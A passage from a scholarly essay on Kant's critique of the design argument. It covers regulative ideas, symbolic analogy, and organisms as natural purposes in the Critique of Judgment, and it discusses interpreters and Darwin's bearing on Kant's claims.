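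A page later Kant writes that we not only may but must assume a wise and all-powerful author of the world (A697/B725). He means the relative assumption, although out of context this sounds like a return to the design argument. He adds at once that the assumption does not extend our knowledge beyond possible experience.

### Comparing relations instead of things

If theists accept Hume's objection and stop ascribing a human understanding and will to God, they are left with abstract terms such as "eternal" and "omnipotent", from which we learn nothing definite. Kant addresses this problem with an account of analogy in §§57–58 of the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*.

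Kant uses the word "analogy" for a perfect similarity between two relations, where the things themselves may be completely unlike (4:357–358). People usually call two things analogous if they are somewhat alike. For example, if one person does something to another, she gives the other a right to do the same to her under the same conditions. If one body pushes another, the second pushes back just as hard. A right is nothing like a push, but Kant holds that the relation is the same in both cases.

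His theological example has four terms:

*the happiness of children : the love of their parents = the welfare of humankind : x*

Here x is the unknown in God that we call love. In arithmetic, three terms of a proportion are enough to calculate the fourth, so if the first three are 2, 3 and 4, the fourth is 6. In philosophy, Kant says, three terms give us only the relation to the fourth and not the fourth term itself (A179–180/B222). So we may say that x is related to human welfare as the love of parents is to their children's happiness, without supposing that x resembles any human feeling. His comparison of the world with a ship and its builder works the same way. Kant calls this *symbolic anthropomorphism*, because the human element is in our language and we do not ascribe it to God.

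Defenders of the design argument, by contrast, infer from a resemblance between things that the world's cause is like a shipwright. Kant's analogy does not involve this inference, so it avoids his objections to the design argument.

But Kant may not be able to separate relations from things so neatly. A builder is related to a ship by working from a plan, so anything related to the world in exactly this way would also need a plan. Kant says that the relation here is merely that of cause to effect (4:358). But then the tide is related to the ripples in the sand in the same way, and mentioning a builder adds nothing. He gives a better answer in another footnote, where he says that he compares only the effects. We know both the order of the world and the works of human reason, and we call the world's unknown cause "a reason" because these effects are alike in their conformity to reason (4:360).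 The analogy then describes the world as having the sort of order we know from things that people make on purpose. This gives theology very little, but it may be enough to guide inquirers, who need to know only what sort of order to look for.

### The flattened earth and the anatomist

Kant holds that the highest unity inquirers can look for is purposive, meaning that things are connected as means and ends. He claims that assuming a supreme intelligence in order to look for this unity can always benefit inquiry and never harm it (A686–688/B714–716).

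In the first, a naturalist studies the shape of the earth, a ball slightly flattened at the poles. If she assumes that a wise author gave it this shape, she will ask what the flattening is good for. Kant answers in a footnote that the bulge at the equator is in effect a mountain so large that other mountains, such as those an earthquake might raise, can never noticeably shift the earth's axis. On a perfect sphere, even small hills would keep shifting it. He calls the arrangement wise, but he readily explains it mechanically, by the equilibrium of an earth that was once fluid.

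Assuming a purpose leads the naturalist to ask what the bulge does. She still needs mechanics to answer that and to explain how the bulge arose. What she discovers about the axis is true whether or not anyone intended the bulge. Someone who had never thought about a wise author could have made the same discovery by studying how bodies spin. So the example shows that assuming a purpose can suggest a good question, but not that nobody would have asked it otherwise. Kant says we can make a number of discoveries this way, but he names nobody who did.

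Kant's other example is the anatomists' assumption that every part of an animal has some use. An anatomist can be wrong about a particular organ, and colleagues can show that it does not do what he said. But nobody can prove that an organ has no use, because it may have one that nobody has thought of. Physiologists therefore never have to give up the general assumption, but Kant does not take this as evidence that it is true. He says that, as a description of animals, it goes much further than observation can justify, so he treats it as regulative.

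Kant says the worst the assumption can do is lead us to expect a purposive connection where we find only a mechanical one. We then miss an additional unity, but we keep all the unity that mechanical laws give us.

Kant seems to underestimate the harm that assuming a purpose can do. An anatomist who looks for the use of a useless part may search for years with no obvious point at which to stop, since nobody can ever show her that the part has no use. She may also settle for a use that merely sounds plausible. Kant recognizes such problems elsewhere in the Appendix, where he describes people who dispute whether the differences between families and nations are hereditary or due to accidents of circumstance. He thinks that each side mistakes its own preference, for variety or for unity, for an insight into the object, and he says that such mistakes delay the discovery of the truth for a long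 time (A667–668/B695–696). So his claim that the assumption is harmless can hold at most for inquirers who never forget that it is only a rule for searching.

### Lazy reason and perverted reason

Kant describes two ways of forgetting this. He calls one *lazy reason*, after an ancient argument that seeing a doctor is pointless because, if you are fated to recover, you will recover with or without one. He applies the name to every principle that leads us to treat an investigation as finished (A689–691/B717–719). For example, someone might say that God wisely put the mountains where they are, and so not look for their geological causes. Kant had made much the same complaint about physico-theology in 1763. He now extends it to philosophers who explain the unity of a person by a simple soul and therefore see no need to study our inner life empirically.

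Kant's remedy, surprisingly, is to assume more purpose in nature. People who see purposes only in certain parts of nature, such as the distribution of land or the bodies of animals, easily come to think of these parts as special arrangements outside the ordinary course of things. If they regard the whole of nature as purposive through universal laws, they still have to look for the law after naming a purpose. Kant follows this advice when he explains the flattening of the earth.

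*Perverted reason* reverses the proper order of inquiry (A692–693/B720–721). The inquirer should look for purposive connections by physical investigation and believe in them as far as she finds them. Instead, she assumes that an author of nature exists, imagines him as like a human being, and decides what he must have wanted. She then imposes these purposes on nature and offers them as proof that he exists. The hiker would make the same mistake if she decided that the scratches were a prayer, read each row as a line of it, and then cited the prayer as evidence of a scribe. Reimarus came close to this mistake when he put an intending maker into his general premise.

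Kant also says that if we begin with a purposive being, we give up the unity of nature, because we make that unity foreign and accidental to the things themselves. This seems to me the remark in the Appendix that most damages the design argument.

Kant recommends looking for order that follows from the natures of things, according to universal laws. Whenever an inquirer finds such order, defenders of the design argument can no longer cite it as evidence. They could not cite the honeycomb, for example, if wax formed hexagons by itself. So this practice gradually removes the evidence on which the argument relies.

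### Whether God willed it or nature arranged it

Kant allows inquirers to speak of purposes and even to derive them from God's will, provided that when they find purposive unity, they regard it as "a matter of complete indifference" whether they say that God wisely willed it or that nature wisely arranged it (A699/B727).

Kant thinks it should make no difference whether we say "God willed it" or "nature arranged it", because we adopted the idea of God only to help us find unity in nature according to universal laws. Both ways of speaking serve this purpose equally well, since they leave us with the same laws to discover. An inquirer can use this condition to check herself. If she accepts "God willed it" as an explanation where she would have kept investigating "nature arranged it", she has started to use the idea constitutively.

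Indifference between speaking of God and speaking of nature applies only to the study of nature, so a religious person need not be indifferent in her prayers. Even there, Kant slightly prefers to speak of nature, as he thinks philosophers have generally done, because we then claim no more than we are entitled to and keep our attention on nature (A700–701/B728–729).

Some of Kant's sentences are hard to reconcile with this view. He says that the more purposiveness we discover, the more we confirm the legitimacy of our idea (A699/B727). This is consistent if he means that the idea has proved useful as a rule for searching. But he also says that students of nature follow the idea of an author in order to gain knowledge of that author's existence from the purposiveness they find (A694/B722). After his criticism of the proofs of God's existence, Kant cannot expect them to succeed. He adds, however,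 that the idea remains correct as a regulative principle whether or not they do. Elsewhere in the book he allows them a weaker kind of assent, which he calls doctrinal belief.

### Whether systematic unity is only a method

The main difficulty in the Appendix is that Kant seems to give two incompatible accounts of what inquirers assume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Critique of Metaphysics* points out that he sometimes suggests only that we ought to look for systematic unity, but at other times that we must assume nature itself conforms to our demand for it.

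Both accounts appear in Kant's discussion of mental powers such as memory, imagination and wit, which may all be forms of one basic power. He first says that we must look for such a power without asserting that it exists (A649/B677). He then says that we presuppose this kind of unity even after every attempt to find it has failed, and that economy of principles is a law of nature (A650/B678). He also says that chemists who look for a single earth are not merely trying to save themselves trouble, because everyone who searches in this way presupposes that the unity exists in nature (A653/B681).

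He gives an argument for the stronger account (A650–651/B678–679):

1. We have to look for unity in nature, because otherwise we could not use the understanding coherently and would have no sufficient mark of empirical truth.
2. If nature might lack this unity, then our search might have an aim that is contrary to nature.
3. We cannot have learned from observation that nature has this unity, because we need the search in order to make coherent use of observations.
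4. So we must presuppose that nature has it.

The premises seem to support only a weaker conclusion. Someone can look for her keys in the kitchen without presupposing that they are there, as long as she has no good reason to think they aren't. Paul Guyer has made this objection to a related argument in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. He argues that a scientist can look for order in nature if she has no reason to believe that nature is chaotic. He thinks that the Appendix succeeds only in describing a useful method. This reading makes Kant's position easy to defend, but it requires treating his stronger statements as mistakes.

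Kant has a better argument for the stronger account a few pages later. If we could find no similarity at all among the things we encounter, we would have no concept of a kind, and therefore no understanding (A653–654/B681–682). We need connections between concepts to check one judgment against another. For example, a jeweller who judges that a nugget is gold expects it to dissolve in aqua regia, and she withdraws her judgment if it doesn't. Being able to make such checks may be what Kant means by a mark of empirical truth. Ido Geiger develops this thought into the general view that an empirical concept has meaning only through its relations to other concepts in a system.

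This shows that we presuppose something about nature itself, but much less than Kant wants. We need only some similarities and reliable connections, and a world with forty unrelated basic laws could have plenty of both. Kant admits that we cannot tell in advance how much similarity there is (A654/B682). His argument doesn't establish a complete system, let alone a purposive one.

Gerd Buchdahl tried to account for Kant's stronger statements about systematic unity by asking what makes a regularity a law. On his reading, the categories guarantee that every event has some cause, but not that we can find any particular causal laws. A regularity counts as a law for us because it has a place in a system of other laws, which we build by following the ideas of reason. Systematic unity is therefore part of what we mean by calling something a law, and not just a convenience. This explains why Kant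 connects unity with empirical truth, but not why we should keep finding regularities in nature that fit into our system.

Michelle Grier (2009), in *The Regulative Employment of Reason*, takes Kant's talk of illusion seriously and separates unavoidable illusions from the fallacies people commit because of them. She argues that when we follow the rule of seeking unity, nature inevitably seems to us to be a complete whole already. This is no more an error than seeing a lorry beyond the glass, and we go wrong only if we reason about the whole as an object we know. Henry Allison later adopted a similar view. This reading fits the image of the mirror well, and it explains why Kant says both that we presuppose unity and that we do not know of it. But an assumption can be unavoidable without being justified, so the reading does not by itself explain why Kant calls this one objectively valid.

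Marcus Willaschek's solution is to distinguish two uses of one principle. Watkins describes it in *Kant on the Sources of Metaphysics*, a review of Willaschek's 2018 book of the same name. The principle states that if something conditioned exists, then all its conditions exist too, and with them something unconditioned. An inquirer uses it regulatively when she adopts it as a "metaphysically harmless" hypothesis and looks for consequences that might confirm it. She uses it constitutively when she takes it to be a true description of reality. Willaschek thinks she needs the hypothesis because her knowledge always has gaps, which she can fill only if she supposes that the missing conditions exist and looks for them.

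Watkins doubts that Kant had one principle with two uses in mind, because there is little direct evidence for this before the Appendix. Kant may instead have had two principles, a command to seek the unconditioned and a statement that it exists. Watkins also raises a problem for Willaschek's view that ideas of reason represent objects only symbolically. If that view is right, it is unclear what someone who adopts a hypothesis about the unconditioned is supposing.

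The word "hypothesis" raises a further problem. Scientists normally lose confidence in a hypothesis after repeated failures, whereas Kant says that we keep presupposing unity however often we fail to find it. He also denies that the laws of unity, variety and continuity are merely tentative suggestions (A660–661/B688–689). Willaschek's reading is compatible with these claims if the hypothesis is vague enough. Kant says that we should regard order as grounded in nature while leaving open where it is and how far it extends (A668/B696). No particular result could count against so indefinite an assumption or establish it.

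None of these readings accounts for everything Kant says, probably because he uses the word "unity" for several things. We cannot think about nature without presupposing that some things in it are alike and that some regularities are reliable, so his stronger account is right about this kind of unity. But we can aim at a complete system without presupposing that one exists, so Guyer's objection succeeds there, and Willaschek's harmless hypothesis describes the inquirer's attitude better than Kant's talk of necessity. The idea of a wise author makes that aim vivid, but Kant gives us no reason to think that nature has to conform to it.

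Kant returned to the problem in 1790 and assigned the presupposition of purposiveness to reflecting judgment. Scholars disagree about how much he changed his mind. Horstmann (2013), in *The Problem of Purposiveness and the Objective Validity of Judgments*, reports that Allison sees only a new interpretation of systematic unity, and that Guyer seems to agree. Horstmann thinks Kant's position changed substantially. In 1781 the categories and the forms of perception were supposed to be enough to explain how experience is possible, and purposiveness was not among them. By 1790 Kant claimed that experience would be incomprehensible without it. Horstmann thinks Kant changed his position because he had come to see that his earlier theory could not account for living things as genuine objects of nature.

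## Judging organisms as purposes

In 1781 Kant recommended assuming a purpose anywhere in nature, because doing so might lead to a discovery and he thought it could do no harm. In 1790 he narrowed and strengthened this claim in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (translated by J. H. Bernard as *Kant's Critique of Judgement*, 1914). There he says that the assumption is useful but not necessary for studying nature as a whole. He thinks we need it for plants and animals, because we cannot even think of something as an organism without also thinking that someone designed it (5:398).

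The narrowing excludes most of the cases physico-theologians had collected in which one thing in nature is useful to another. For example, when the sea withdrew from northern Europe, it left the sandy soil in which pines grow best. Kant points out that if nature deposited the sand for the sake of the pines, then the sea's retreat was also a means to that end (5:367). In the Arctic, snow makes travel by sleigh possible, reindeer pull the sleighs, currents bring driftwood, and sea animals supply food, clothing and fuel. Kant sees no reason why people have to live there at all, however well these things seem arranged for them, and suspects that quarrels drove them there. One thing's usefulness to another shows a purpose of nature only if nature also intended the thing that benefits, and we cannot learn that by observing nature.

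The parts of an organism are useful to the organism itself, so we can judge them purposive without first settling what the organism is for.

### The hexagon and the tree

Before turning to organisms, Kant imagines a man who finds a regular hexagon drawn in the sand in a seemingly uninhabited country (5:370). The man considers the sea, the wind and the animals whose footprints he recognises, but it seems infinitely unlikely that any of them made the figure, so he concludes that it came from someone who had the concept of a hexagon. Kant adds, in Latin, "I see the trace of a human being", from a story about the philosopher Aristippus, who was shipwrecked on Rhodes, saw geometrical figures on the beach and told his companions to take heart.

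As with the honeycomb, the inference depends on what the material does when left alone. Kant advises us to treat regular bodies as mechanically produced for as long as we can (5:411). The inference also depends on there being people who draw hexagons. Since the man knows of such people, he can say outright that one of them was here.

A tree also has a form that we cannot derive from the laws of matter we know, but Kant does not conclude that somebody made it. He says provisionally that a thing is a natural purpose if it is both cause and effect of itself (5:371), and finds this in a tree in three ways:

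- It produces another tree of the same species. The species is therefore the effect of earlier trees and the cause of later ones.
- It produces itself as an individual by growing. A crystal or a snowdrift gets bigger when more of the same material settles on it, but a tree first turns what it takes in into its own kind of substance.
- Its parts maintain one another. The tree produces the leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, since repeatedly stripping them kills it. A bud grafted onto another tree goes on producing its own kind of plant there, so we can even regard each twig as a separate plant that lives on the rest.

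Kant then replaces the phrase "cause and effect of itself" with two more exact conditions (5:373). The existence and form of the parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole. The parts must also combine into a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form.

A watch meets the condition about the whole, since we can understand why a small toothed wheel is there, and why it has that many teeth, only from how the whole watch works. But the watch fails the condition about mutual production. One wheel moves another without producing it, and a watch does not replace a lost part, repair itself, or make other watches out of material that it finds and organises (5:374). The cause of the wheels lies outside the watch, in a person who had an idea of the whole. Kant therefore says that a machine has only moving power, whereas an organism also has formative power, which it passes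 on to materials that did not have it.

Because of this contrast, Kant thinks we say far too little about an organism when we compare it with a work of human art, as the design argument does. The comparison suggests an artificer outside the organism. Comparing organisms with life in general does not help either, because we would have to suppose that matter itself is alive or that a soul inhabits and shapes it, and neither makes the organism easier to understand. Strictly speaking, he concludes, the organisation of nature has "nothing analogous to any causality we know" (5:375). He keeps the comparison with art only as a distant analogy that helps us investigate organisms.

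Kant said that no artificial instrument could have parts that produce one another. William Paley, whose *Natural Theology* (1802) made the watch the most famous example in the English design argument, answered this claim without mentioning Kant. He imagined a watch that could produce other watches, and argued that its finder would admire the watchmaker even more. If such a watch is possible, Kant's claim was wrong. But Paley's example shows only that something that produces its own kind might have a maker, which Kant never denied, so it does not restore the inference from a tree to a maker.

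Kant derives from the two conditions a principle for studying organisms, that every part is both an end and a means and nothing is there in vain (5:376). He applies it even to an animal's skin, bones and hair. These may form by mechanical deposits, but we have to judge whatever collects the right material, shapes it and puts it in the right place teleologically, that is, in terms of purposes. Once we have the idea of purpose from organisms, we may try it on the rest of nature. Kant suggests that lice encourage people to keep clean, and that dreams keep the vital organs moving during sleep, especially after a heavy meal (5:379–380). He finds such speculations entertaining and sometimes instructive. They also show how little we learn from the principle outside organisms, since someone who looked hard enough could find a good effect of almost any nuisance.

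### Two claims about where organisms come from

Kant distinguishes determining judgment, which applies a concept we already have, from reflecting judgment, which looks for one (5:179–181). What he means by "judging" an organism to be a purpose depends on this distinction. A naturalist who finds an unfamiliar organ in a fish has to use reflecting judgment, and she needs a principle to guide her search. She cannot get this principle from experience, because she needs it to make sense of her experience, and she has no authority to impose it on nature. So, according to Kant, she prescribes it to herself. She considers nature's particular laws as if an understanding other than ours had arranged them so that we could connect them in a system. This is again only a relative assumption.

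In §75 of the *Critique of Judgment*, Kant applies the distinction to organisms and compares two claims (5:397–398). The *claim about production* is that only a cause acting with intentions could have produced organisms. The *claim about judgment* is that, given our cognitive powers, we can judge how organisms are possible only by thinking of such a cause. Kant accepts the claim about judgment and rejects any attempt to assert the claim about production.

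To establish the claim about production, someone would have to show that matter could not produce an organism by its own laws, and Kant says that nobody understands the inner ground of those laws well enough to show this (5:388). She would also have to show that every thinking being needs the idea of purpose to understand organisms, because if only human beings needed it, the need might come from us rather than from the organisms. Observation does not help, because we never observe nature intending anything. We see a heart contract and blood move, and we add the thought that the heart is there to move the blood.

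Kant raises a further difficulty in §74. If somebody proved that an intelligent being made organisms because nature could not, organisms would be products of divine art, and it would be unclear how we could still count them as products of nature (5:397). The defender of design would then have failed to explain organisms as natural purposes, which is what she set out to do.

The claim about judgment requires a proof only about human understanding, not about matter or God. Kant says that the result, stated as a fact about the world, would be "There is a God". But we are entitled to say only that we cannot make the purposiveness of organisms comprehensible to ourselves except by thinking of them, and of the world, as the product of an intelligent cause (5:399–400). In his view, this restricted claim serves every human use of reason equally well.

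Kant's claim about judgment is less modest than it sounds. It does not cover the origin of organisms, but it means that no human being will ever understand them except as purposes. To support this, Kant must show that the obstacle lies in the human understanding itself, and not just in the biology of his time, which later biologists might improve on.

### The four explanations Kant rejects

Before giving that argument, Kant considers how philosophers had tried to explain the purposive look of organisms (5:389–395). He finds two systems that deny any design behind it and two that affirm design. In a note, he lists the explanations they had tried as lifeless matter, a lifeless God, living matter and a living God.

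- *Chance.* Kant answers Epicurus that if chance accounts for the forms that seem purposive to us, and even for the laws of motion that produced them, then Epicurus has explained nothing. We do not even learn why organisms give us the illusion of design.
- *Necessity.* The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza held that everything is a state of a single substance and follows necessarily from its nature. Kant grants that this gives all things a common ground, but denies that it makes them purposive. All the ripples on a pond belong to the same water, for example, but this doesn't make them parts of a plan. If we call everything purposive merely because it is what it is, the word no longer distinguishes an animal from a stone.
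- *Living matter.* Some philosophers attributed life to matter itself, or to a soul of the world. Kant considers living matter a contradiction, because he takes inertia to be the essential character of matter. He also finds the explanation circular. We know of life in matter only from organisms, so we cannot use it to explain them.
- *Theism.* Kant thinks that this is the best of the four, since an intelligent cause could account for the unity of a plan. But theists would first have to prove that matter could not have produced this unity mechanically, and nobody can prove that.

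Some of Kant's objections are stronger than others. He argues that the idea of living matter is contradictory, but this relies on a definition of matter that the idea's defenders would not accept. His charge of circularity does not rely on that definition. His objection to chance works against a theory that explains everything by chance, but not against one in which some arrangements last because of their own properties. Hume's Philo had proposed such a theory, and it does not fit easily under any of Kant's four headings.

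Kant's objection to theism matters most for the design argument. In 1781 he granted the inference to an architect for the sake of argument, but denied that it could establish a creator. Now he no longer grants even the inference to an architect, because for all we know matter could have produced organisms without one.

### A conflict between two maxims

If we have to judge organisms as purposes, we seem to come into conflict with physics. Kant presents this as an *antinomy*, a conflict between principles that both seem unavoidable (5:387). Two maxims are involved:

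- The *mechanical maxim*: we must judge all material things and their forms to be possible according to merely mechanical laws.
- The *purposive maxim*: we cannot judge some material things to be possible according to merely mechanical laws, and we need the idea of a cause that acts for purposes.

If we treat these maxims as statements about the things themselves, we claim both that mechanical laws can produce every material thing and that they cannot produce some. One of these claims must be false, and Kant thinks reason can prove neither. As maxims, he says, they do not contradict each other, because the mechanical maxim requires only that we pursue mechanical explanation as far as we can. For example, a physiologist studying an eye can use the laws of refraction to explain how the lens bends light. When she asks why a lens, a pupil and a retina occur together in the right positions, she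 may think of them as serving sight without denying that some mechanical process, unknown to her, brought them together.

Kant does not present this as a complete solution, although it looks like one. He calls the next section only a preparation for a solution, and seven more sections follow it. The maxims, as worded, are also hard to follow together. Suppose a geometry teacher tells a pupil to solve every problem with ruler and compass, and adds that some problems cannot be solved that way. The pupil can follow both remarks if the teacher meant "try ruler and compass first", but not if he meant exactly what he said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that how Kant resolves the antinomy is controversial, but that treating both maxims as regulative is at least part of his answer.

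In his 1990 book on Kant's critique of teleology, Peter McLaughlin argues that the maxims really conflict and that only the later sections resolve the conflict. On his reading, mechanical explanation means explaining a whole by its parts. Our understanding can explain things only in this way, so we have to apply the mechanical maxim to everything. But we have no reason to assume that everything in nature can be explained this way. Once we give up that assumption, we can accept both that we must look for a mechanical explanation of an organism and that we will not find a complete one.

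Henry Allison gives more weight to the distinction between maxims and statements about objects. He too thinks that Kant needs the later sections, because Kant has to show that our inability to explain a thing mechanically need not mean that the thing could not have arisen mechanically. Angela Breitenbach, in a 2008 article, describes mechanism and teleology as two views of nature with different roles. On her account, we explain natural processes mechanically, but when we regard an organism as purposive, we compare it with the activity of our own reason and do not offer a rival explanation of how it arose.

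In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant treated "every event has a cause" as constitutive of experience. If the mechanical maxim meant the same thing, he could not call it merely a rule for inquiry without undermining that earlier book. McLaughlin's narrower sense of "mechanical" avoids this problem, and it agrees with §77, where Kant describes a mechanically produced whole as the product of its parts and their powers of combining (5:408). On this reading, everything in an organism can have a cause even if we cannot explain the organism from its parts.

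Breitenbach's reading makes the two maxims easiest to reconcile, and it fits Kant's remark that reflecting on something in terms of purposes is different from explaining it. But it doesn't by itself account for Kant's insistence that mechanical explanation must always fall short. We also need the argument about the human understanding that McLaughlin emphasises.

### A mind that starts from the whole

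Kant gives this argument in §77 (5:405–410). He calls our understanding *discursive*, which means that it works through general concepts and has to wait for the senses to supply particular things. The concept of a leaf, for instance, doesn't tell us whether the next leaf will have a smooth or a toothed edge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We explain a material whole as the joint effect of its parts and their forces.
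2. In an organism, the parts seem to depend on the whole for their form and arrangement.
3. We cannot understand how the whole itself could make its parts possible, since for us the parts come first.
4. We can, however, understand how an *idea* of the whole could come first and direct the arrangement of the parts, as a builder's plan directs the arrangement of bricks.
5. When the idea of a thing is the cause of the thing, the thing is a purpose. So we have to think of organisms as purposes.

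Kant then asks us to conceive of an *intuitive* understanding, one that grasps a whole directly and goes from the whole to its parts. Such an understanding would not see the parts' fit as luck. It would not need to think of a prior plan, or therefore use the concept of purpose, and it might find the ground of an organism in the mechanism of nature. Kant does not claim that such an understanding exists. He needs only a non-contradictory idea of one to show that our kind of understanding may not be the only possible kind.

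His closest illustration is space. We can mark off a region of space only within a larger space, so its parts depend on the whole. But space does not produce anything, and Kant says it only resembles the kind of ground we are looking for. He locates the real ground in whatever underlies appearances, about which we can know nothing. If material things were things in themselves, he adds, we could not leave open the possibility that mechanism and purpose have a common ground underlying appearances. This part of his solution therefore depends on his doctrine of appearances, and readers who reject that doctrine need another way to reconcile the maxims.

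Kant's idea of an intuitive understanding answers the defender of design. She argues from "we cannot understand an organism without a plan" to "there was a plan", and he has described how the premise could be true and the conclusion false. The idea gives less support to the premise itself. At step 4, Kant assumes that we can understand how the parts depend on the whole only if an idea of the whole comes first. But his own example of a tree suggests another possibility. The leaves of a young tree owe their form partly to its parent, a whole tree with working leaves, and nobody had to have an idea of that tree.

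### What an architect does not explain

We have to think of an intelligent cause, but in §78 Kant rejects two ways of using this cause as an explanation (5:410). The first starts from the supreme architect and works down to nature. But we don't know how such a being acts or what ideas it has, so we cannot derive the structure of a beetle from it. The second starts from the beetle's apparent purposiveness and explains it by a cause that acts for purposes, which only repeats the observation in other words. Even if an architect did create every species directly, saying so would not advance our knowledge of nature.

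Kant still thinks we should keep the principle of purposes as a "heuristic principle", a rule that helps us discover particular laws (5:411). A physiologist who asks what the valves in a vein are for may discover that they stop blood from flowing backwards. She can then use the laws of pressure to explain how they do it. In Kant's terms, she *subordinates* mechanism to purpose, because she treats the mechanical process as a means to an end. He says we can never determine how much mechanism can explain about an organism in this way, so he tells naturalists to go as far with it as they can (5:415).

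Kant warns against mixing mechanism and purpose in a single explanation. His example is a maggot, which many people believed could arise from decaying matter. If we explain the maggot by what the decaying matter does on its own, we cannot also explain it as the product of that same matter guided by a cause that intended to make a maggot (5:411–412). Both accounts may have the same ultimate ground, but we do not know that ground and so cannot use it to explain anything.

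Kant's views on embryology show how this advice might work in practice (5:422–424). According to the theory of individual preformation, God formed every future organism at the beginning of the world, and reproduction merely lets each one unfold. According to the rival theory of epigenesis, parents produce a new organism. Kant prefers epigenesis, partly because hybrids are hard to explain if each animal existed complete before its parents met, and partly because epigenesis appeals to the supernatural as little as possible and leaves everything after the first beginning to nature. He praises the Göttingen naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, who attributed growth and reproduction to a formative drive in matter that was already organised. Neither Blumenbach nor Kant tried to explain how matter first became organised.

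### What "purposiveness" means

The concept of a natural purpose looks contradictory, because a purpose seems to be something designed and a natural thing seems not to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem remains even if we only regard organisms *as if* someone had designed them, because we still need to know in what respect to treat them like artefacts. Kant's commentators disagree about this because they disagree about what he means by purposiveness.

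Hannah Ginsborg starts from Kant's description of purposiveness as the lawfulness of what is contingent (5:404), and she takes this lawfulness to be *normative*. To call a thing purposive is to say that it is subject to a standard for how it ought to be. For example, a heart with a leaking valve is defective, but a cracked stone is not. Ginsborg argues that we can apply such standards to organisms without supposing that anyone designed them to meet the standards. If she is right, the idea of a natural purpose involves no contradiction.

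Rachel Zuckert starts from the same description but understands it as the *unity of the diverse*. A heart, a lung and a liver differ greatly, and the general laws of matter do not require them to occur together, yet they form one animal. This fits Kant's tree very well, because its parts depend on one another. It seems less helpful with the leaking valve, because a sick animal is also a unity of diverse parts, and we need a further reason to say that its unity is worse than it should be.

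Thomas Teufel argued in 2011 that to call a thing purposive is to make a claim about its causal history, namely that it came from a process guided by a concept. In *Kant and Teleology* (2025), he develops this view from Kant's definition of purposiveness as the causality of a concept with respect to its object (5:220). He separates two questions that we usually ask together about an artefact such as a hammer: where it came from, which directs us back to the concept that helped to produce it, and what it is for, which directs us forward to the driving of nails. Teufel holds that only the first question belongs to Kant's technical notion of purposiveness, and that this notion leaves out the maker's desires, aims and intentions. It requires only that a concept caused the thing and that the thing is what the concept represents.

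On Teufel's account, the judgment rests on a principle that we bring to experience, not on an inference from an organism's features to its history. It gives us a sense that the thing originated in its concept, whether or not it did, and a sense of how the thing is supposed to be. With a beautiful object, we can find nothing in experience that satisfies this second sense, so we have purposiveness without a purpose. With an organ, we can find out what it does and treat that as what it is supposed to do. Teufel therefore gets the standard that interests Ginsborg, but derives it from the thing's supposed origin in a concept.

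Kant's text gives some support to both Ginsborg and Teufel. He repeatedly says that we cannot think of organisms except as the products of a designing cause, which is hard to reconcile with Ginsborg's view that we can leave design out. But in §65 he denies that the idea of the whole is the cause that determines the parts of a natural purpose, because the thing would then be a product of art. The idea is only the ground on which the person judging recognises the parts' unity (5:373). This passage is awkward for Teufel, but he can reply that Kant is describing what we may assert about the organism, whereas a reflecting judgment of purposiveness presents a causal history without asserting it.

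Several commentators try to save the concept of a natural purpose without settling this dispute. James Kreines agrees with Ginsborg that the notion of a purpose includes a standard, but denies that Kant thinks organisms actually are purposes. Claus Beisbart thinks we can conceive of an organism as like an artefact simply by thinking of its parts as produced by one another and by the whole. But Andrea Gambarotto considers the concept incoherent, because Kant never managed to free purposes from intentions. His criticism is strongest where Kant moves from the observable mutual production of a tree's parts to a designing cause that we cannot observe. Beisbart's proposal avoids that step, but makes it harder to see why Kant thought the step was unavoidable.

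### The Newton of a blade of grass

Kant was so confident in the claim about judgment that he called it absurd for human beings to hope for another Newton who would explain how even a blade of grass is produced by natural laws that no intention has ordered (5:400). He had thought something similar since 1755, when he wrote that we would understand the formation of all the heavenly bodies sooner than that of a single herb or caterpillar (1:230). In §77 he extends the claim to every finite mind of the same kind as ours, however much more powerful, so more knowledge would not help (5:409).

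Kant accepts that species may be related. In §80 he notices that many animals share a plan, with some bones shortened and others lengthened, and says that this strengthens the suspicion of descent from a common parent (5:418–419). He allows an "archaeologist of nature" to suppose that the earth first gave birth to creatures of less purposive form, whose descendants became better adapted to where they lived. Water animals might gradually have turned into marsh animals, and these into land animals. Kant calls this a daring venture of reason, one that has probably occurred to most acute naturalists. He says that it involves no contradiction, but that experience offers no example of it.

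Kant, however, places two restrictions on the archaeologist. She must attribute to the original mother of all these creatures an organisation already directed towards them, since otherwise their purposive form would be inconceivable. She must also regard any inherited variation as the development of a useful capacity that the species had from the start. If unpurposive changes could enter the line of descent, Kant argues, we could no longer rely on the principle that everything an organism passes on has a purpose (5:420).

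Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) removed both restrictions. According to Darwin, small inherited differences arise regardless of whether they will be useful. Organisms with helpful differences tend to leave more offspring, so those differences accumulate over many generations. A bird's wing can be suited to flight because earlier, slightly different wings helped the ancestors that had them. The parts still depend on the whole, as Kant required, but the wholes they depend on are earlier organisms that really existed, not an idea of a future one. Darwin supplied the alternative that Kant overlooked at step 4 of his argument. Ernst Haeckel, the zoologist who did most to promote Darwin's theory in Germany, declared that Darwin was the Newton Kant had thought impossible.

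Haeckel was right about one part of Kant's claim. Kant had said that human beings could not understand how purposive form arises without thinking of a designing cause, and Darwin showed that they can. Kant meant his claim to hold however far knowledge advanced, so he cannot accommodate Darwin as an unexpected exception.

But Darwin did not explain everything in Kant's remark about the blade of grass. Natural selection, as Darwin described it, begins with organisms that already grow, maintain themselves and reproduce, the three things Kant found remarkable in a tree. Darwin therefore did not explain how matter first became organised. He also did not explain how a seed develops into a blade of grass. Biologists have since learned a great deal about development from genetics and chemistry, so mechanical explanation has gone further than Kant expected.

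A defender of Kant can also say that selection is not mechanical in his narrow sense, because it explains a wing by a history of successful ancestors and not just by the forces of its parts. This reply saves the wording of the mechanical maxim but not the inference to purposes, because Kant thought that where mechanism fell short, we had to think of a cause acting by design, and selection explains the wing without one.

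Darwin's theory supports Kant's refusal to assert that organisms could only have been produced intentionally. In 1790 Kant wrote that it would be presumptuous to deny that nature contains a hidden ground sufficient to produce organisms without any intention (5:400). He was wrong only in thinking that we would never discover this ground. Darwin did not show that biologists can identify an organ, or decide what to ask about it, without considering what it does. That part of Kant's claim is about how we study existing organisms, and an account of their origin does not settle it.

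## Whether the assumption is a belief, a fiction or something else

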